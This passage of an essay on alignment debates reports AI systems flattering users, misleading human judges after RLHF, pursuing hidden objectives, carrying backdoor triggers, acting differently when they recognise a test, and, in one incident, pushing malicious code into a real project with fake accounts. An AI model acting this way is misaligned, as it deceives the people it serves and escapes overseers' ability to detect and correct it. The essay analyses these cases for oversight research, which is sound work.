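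One commenter drew the opposite lesson from the air conditioner. They owned the same model, and it had cooled their flat by about 10°C in a heatwave of 39–40°C. Anyone reasoning from theory that it couldn't work would have missed facts about the building, such as the ventilation that was already pushing cooler air from the hallway into the flat. The commenter granted that theory can settle a question when people have thoroughly tested the laws behind it, which is why nobody needs to test every perpetual-motion machine. Alignment has no such laws yet, so they wanted researchers to build small AI systems, try to align them and work up from there. Another reader replied that a method could work well on weak systems and fail only when a system became powerful enough to get around it.

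Wentworth had only called the machine inefficient, though. His own experience supports the use of theory, because he noticed the flaw before he switched the unit on, when he opened the box and couldn't find a second hose. But he couldn't tell from theory alone how serious the flaw was, because that depended on the exhaust temperature, which somebody had to measure.

### The argument in 2025

Three years after Wentworth's essay, Max Harms, an alignment researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, replied to it in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?* (2025). Harms works on corrigibility, which he described in Doom Debates' *AI Corrigibility Debate* as an AI robustly working to keep its human principal in charge. He imagined an AI about as capable as a thousand very clever people, whose training had made it roughly but not perfectly corrigible. Its developers could read its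 thoughts, control how many copies ran and employ experts to look for flaws. Harms asked whether they could get from there to a fully corrigible AI by trial and error.

Harms and Wentworth both thought failure was likely, but only Wentworth was sure of it. Harms, who said he was thinking out loud, guessed that a sudden jump in ability had a 25% chance of ruining the project, deception or hidden problems 50%, and confusion about what corrigibility means 70%. If those risks are independent, the chance of avoiding all of them is 0.75 × 0.5 × 0.3, or about 11%. Nobody had tried anything like his proposal, and according to an interview with Harms recorded that October, essentially no experimental work had followed from it.

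Wentworth objected that Harms was counting on the AI to search its own mind for problems. Training can reward an AI for text that sounds like the result of such a search, but it can't directly reward the search, and faking the search may be easier than doing it. Harms compared the AI to an algebra student. A student who passes one test may be cheating, but each harder test they pass is more evidence that they understand algebra. Wentworth answered that when people measure something easy in place of something hard, they usually misunderstand how the two are related. They may not know whether a result is evidence for or against what they care about, and would do better to ignore it.

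That goes too far as a general rule, since employers and teachers regularly learn something from imperfect tests. It is more plausible for an AI that can tell when someone is testing it, and Harms took that possibility seriously too.

*The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* (2025) predicts that trial and error will quickly fix all the detectable problems with corrigibility, then "run out of fuel" before it reaches the main ones. Wentworth's toy model makes a similar prediction.

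Harms also asked whether many other fields make progress despite problems like these. Wentworth mostly thought not. He said the fields that progress have found ways around such problems, and the rest stagnate or fake progress. One way is market feedback, which can work if a reasonable fraction of customers can recognise what is wrong. In 2022 he had written that other industries "do not, in fact, work like that", but by 2025 he was saying that some do, if enough of the people judging the product can see its flaws.

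## Can overseers see what is wrong with an AI system?

In Wentworth's air-conditioner example, laypeople miss a flaw that experts knew about, but his conclusion about AI requires experts to miss flaws too. AI companies employ researchers to look for misbehaviour, and these researchers have far better tools than a customer who judges an air conditioner by the cold air from its vent.

Wentworth extrapolates from buyers to experts, but most of his examples don't support that step. He later wrote that most of the software engineers he knows at big technology companies will happily explain why their own product is a "trash fire". He also guessed that the engineers who design household goods often know they are making trade-offs a fully informed customer would reject. In those cases someone knows about the problem, but the organisation doesn't act on it. Medicine is his best example of experts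 being wrong, since researchers and doctors believed findings that later failed to replicate.

A company whose engineers already know about a problem needs to listen to them. Listening won't help if nobody knows, which makes Wentworth's case for deeper theory much stronger.

### Is checking work easier than doing it?

In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (June 2024), Wentworth tried to trace most of his disagreement with Christiano to a single belief. He guessed that Christiano thinks it is generally easy to verify whether a piece of work is good. If it is, people can delegate alignment research to AI systems and reject any bad results. Wentworth thinks the person delegating is usually the bottleneck, because they don't fully understand what they want or know what to pay attention to. He expects AI systems to produce alignment research with important flaws that human readers will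 overlook.

He looked around his house for evidence, at his keyboard, water bottle, carpet and refrigerator. He claimed that if he picked one of these at random and researched it in depth, he would usually find it was bad in ways he hadn't noticed and would gladly have paid to fix. When a commenter asked for cases that others could check, he said the claim was testable but very costly to test. He later gave one example. His neck gets sore at a badly arranged desk, but he adjusts to the awkward angle without noticing and has to work out the cause afterwards.

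A commenter brought up P versus NP, the question of whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. Most computer scientists think the answer is no, which makes checking look easier than solving. Wentworth replied that most real problems aren't like that, and used the refrigerator again as an example. He can't write down a test for whether a particular fridge is the best one by his own long-term values. If an AI handed him a proof that it was, he couldn't tell whether the proof made the right assumptions about those values. Another commenter pointed out that this makes the question vague, not hard to check, because someone who can't say what the best fridge would be can't design it either.

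Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at Google DeepMind, made a similar objection: Wentworth had attacked the claim that verification is easy, but he and Christiano defend the claim that it is *easier than* doing the work. Shah said he didn't much care whether his fridge had flaws he had missed, unless building a better one from scratch would be easier than noticing them. Another commenter said that looking into popular products mostly taught them about clever features they hadn't appreciated. Shoppers have little time for research, and a product can be well worth buying even if it has plenty of room for improvement.

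Mark Xu, who had worked with Christiano at the Alignment Research Center, said the post misdescribed Christiano's view. According to Xu, Christiano doesn't think verification is generally easy, and thinks hiring is hard because it is difficult to verify that someone is good at their job. Xu also accused Wentworth of shifting from claiming that some properties are hard to verify to claiming that most important ones are.

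Wentworth answered that a single property is enough to make outsourcing a system's alignment unsafe, if people must get that property right to survive and can't verify it. He suggested two possible examples, whether the system strategically deceives people and whether it builds another AI. This argument is better than the one about household goods and doesn't depend on comparisons with them. One fatal flaw makes an AI system a bad choice, even though a fridge with one hidden flaw is still worth buying.

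Xu replied that strategic deception covers many behaviours, some of which people can detect. Catching those would show developers how likely their training methods are to produce deceptive systems, and they could stop until they understood more. But he gave poor odds to a company committed to building powerful AI regardless. The LessWrong moderator arguing with him thought it more likely than not that an AI company would knowingly release deceptive systems. By then they disagreed far more about how companies would respond to a warning than about whether one would come.

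Shah also offered a case for delegation that doesn't require easy verification. Suppose people have AI systems twice as smart as they are, and must now align systems four times as smart. If they have aligned the first systems, those can help with the next. If they haven't, Shah doubts that more research by humans alone would change much. That doubt seems too strong, because people who haven't yet handed over the research might still discover that the first systems are misaligned. They are less likely to notice if those systems are also writing the safety reports.

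Christiano had argued with Wentworth about this in 2022. Wentworth asked readers to imagine every possible ten-page alignment proposal. A proposal that is good as well as looking good has to meet an additional, complicated condition, so there are exponentially fewer of these than proposals that only look good. An AI searching for something that looks good would therefore almost always find something bad. Christiano replied that the same argument applies to human authors, and that it was only partly true of them. He found it implausible that an evaluator's skill should make no difference until it was nearly perfect. He thought that fooling people is easier than doing good work when they evaluate it briefly, but that doing good work soon becomes easier when they take a long time and hear from well-informed critics. Wentworth agreed that they had found a central disagreement.

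### When developers train on approval

The closest AI counterpart to the air conditioner is OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o. Among other changes, the update added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), automated tests had generally looked good and the small group of users who tried the update before launch seemed to like it, but some expert testers said the model felt "slightly off". OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy, so it had to choose between the testers' unease and the users' approval, and it released the update because users liked it.

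OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, early usage and feedback had convinced the company that something was wrong, and on Monday it began withdrawing the update completely. Ordinary feedback had probably helped to cause the problem and had then made the update look like an improvement, but it also exposed the problem within three days of release. This supports Wentworth's claim that approval misleads developers and Christiano's claim that they can recover quickly. The case also resembles the software companies whose engineers know what is wrong, since the testers had sensed the problem. But this failure was easy to notice, and a model that flattered people more subtly could have stayed in use much longer.

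Wen, Zhong and colleagues had already tried to measure the effect in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). They trained small language models to answer questions about long stories and to write programs, and paid people to judge the results, allowing three minutes for an answer and ten for a program. In one version of the story task, RLHF raised human approval by 9.4 percentage points but barely improved accuracy. Judges accepted 47% of the wrong answers before the training and 70% after it. The models had learned to invent supporting evidence and to write programs that passed the simple tests people tend to run. Judged by approval alone, the models would have seemed to improve, and the researchers could see the failure only because they had an answer key.

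Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll later found a problem with this work, which for a while had looked like some of the best evidence for Wentworth's prediction. When they tried to build on it, their trained models gave the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, they traced this to the training code, which cut the stories so short that, by their estimate, 86–88% of the questions became unanswerable. The reward model, an automatic judge that stands in for human raters during training, was never given the stories at all, so the model being trained could learn to sound right but not to be right.

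Chandna and his colleagues repeated one version of the experiment with the full stories and a newer model. Accuracy rose from 49%, about chance, to 72%. When they cut the stories short again, it stayed close to chance. They did not repeat the study with human judges, and they checked the programming task only briefly. In a reply published with *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, the original researchers stood by their conclusion. They said cutting text short is common in popular training software, and real people don't have time to check long documents either.

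The corrected experiment supports Christiano's view that a model will often do good work when the judge has enough information to reward it. It is weaker evidence about Wentworth's main worry, which is about work that overseers can't check. A judge who hasn't read the story is a fair stand-in for such an overseer. The critics accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and other work still finds misleading behavior. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that RLHF pushed the share of responses with a perfect rating above 80%, while the model used more empty rhetoric, unverified claims and statements that were true but misleading.

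### When researchers go looking

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues tested expert oversight more directly. They trained a model to do whatever reward models score highly, even where the score reflected a flaw in the reward model and users wouldn't want the result. For example, the model had learned that reward models give higher scores to recipes with chocolate, so it added chocolate where it didn't belong. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. Three found it, using the training data and tools for examining the model's internals, as well as conversations with it. The fourth team, which could talk to the model but had no access to its internals or training data, did not find it.

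An ordinary customer is in the position of the fourth team, while a developer is in the position of the other three. Deliberate search with the right access succeeded where conversation alone did not, which is good evidence against assuming that experts will miss whatever buyers miss. This supports Christiano's side more than Wentworth's. However, the teams knew that somebody had planted something for them to find, an advantage developers usually lack.

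*Emergent Misalignment* (2025), by Jan Betley and colleagues, describes a failure that nobody had planted. The researchers trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant writing code with security holes and not telling the user. In conversations that had nothing to do with code, the resulting model gave malicious advice and said that AI should enslave humans. On a selected set of questions, it gave such answers about 20% of the time, while the original model never did. The effect disappeared when the researchers changed the examples so that users asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class.

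Few researchers had expected this, and customer ratings of the code would not have revealed it. An inexpensive experiment revealed it before anyone was hurt, which is how Christiano hopes people will learn about alignment. But Wentworth can reply that the experts hadn't known to ask the question. The team also trained a version that misbehaved only when a particular trigger appeared in the prompt, so testers who didn't know the trigger would have seen a normal model.

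### When a model recognises the test

Experiments on a model are less informative if it behaves differently when it thinks it is being tested. This problem became pressing in July 2026, when the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise in which it had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had left internet access on, its normal practice at the time, and the model ran without its usual cyber safeguards. In nine of 43 runs it took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it. AISI said no real-world harm resulted.

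AISI's *Incident Report* explains that its security team noticed unusual data leaving the research systems. No user had complained, and no alignment test had flagged a problem. The discovery was partly luck, because the team was watching for security problems, not signs of misalignment. Investigators then searched deliberately by replaying the situation in simulation. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that the model often decided its targets were simulated and gave invalid reasons for thinking so. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They found similar results in models from other companies.

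AISI (2026) also ran newer Claude models through the replay. These attacked less often, but they more often said that they were being tested. Anthropic's training may have fixed some of the problem, or the newer models may have behaved well because they were better at recognising a test. The two organisations disagree about which explanation is right, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). AISI had the same difficulty in a separate study of whether models sabotage safety research. Two Claude models never did so unprompted, but AISI could not rule out that they behaved well because they knew they were being evaluated.

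Of the five cases, this one best supports Wentworth's argument. Once investigators knew about the failure, they could reproduce and study it, as Christiano would expect. But iteration also requires people to know whether a fix has worked, and two expert organisations with detailed records couldn't agree on that. Wentworth worries that training can hide a problem instead of removing it. The model doesn't have to plan any deception for this to happen. It only has to behave differently in a test than it would outside one.

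### The failures missing from the list

Somebody noticed every failure described here, so a list like this will always make overseers look better than they are. In a separate investigation, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests for cases in which its models had broken into real systems, and found three. The search missed a set of transcripts that also involved internet access. Staff found that set in August 2026, while gathering files for an outside evaluator, and it contained a fourth break-in, from January. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company then widened the search to 481 million transcripts. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that an automated first pass had flagged, and found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

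That is reassuring about break-ins, because they leave traces, such as web addresses, that a computer can search for. It is much less reassuring about a model that gives subtly bad research advice, because nobody knows what to search for.

Planting flaws is one way to estimate how many problems overseers miss, because the organisers know what is there. Three of four teams succeeded, which is a real success rate, though from a small sample. But planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones. Wen and colleagues tested a detection method that had identified planted bad behaviour almost perfectly, and it did no better than chance on their own models, which they had not deliberately trained to mislead. Faults in their training setup also make that result less certain, and nobody has repeated the experiment with those faults corrected.
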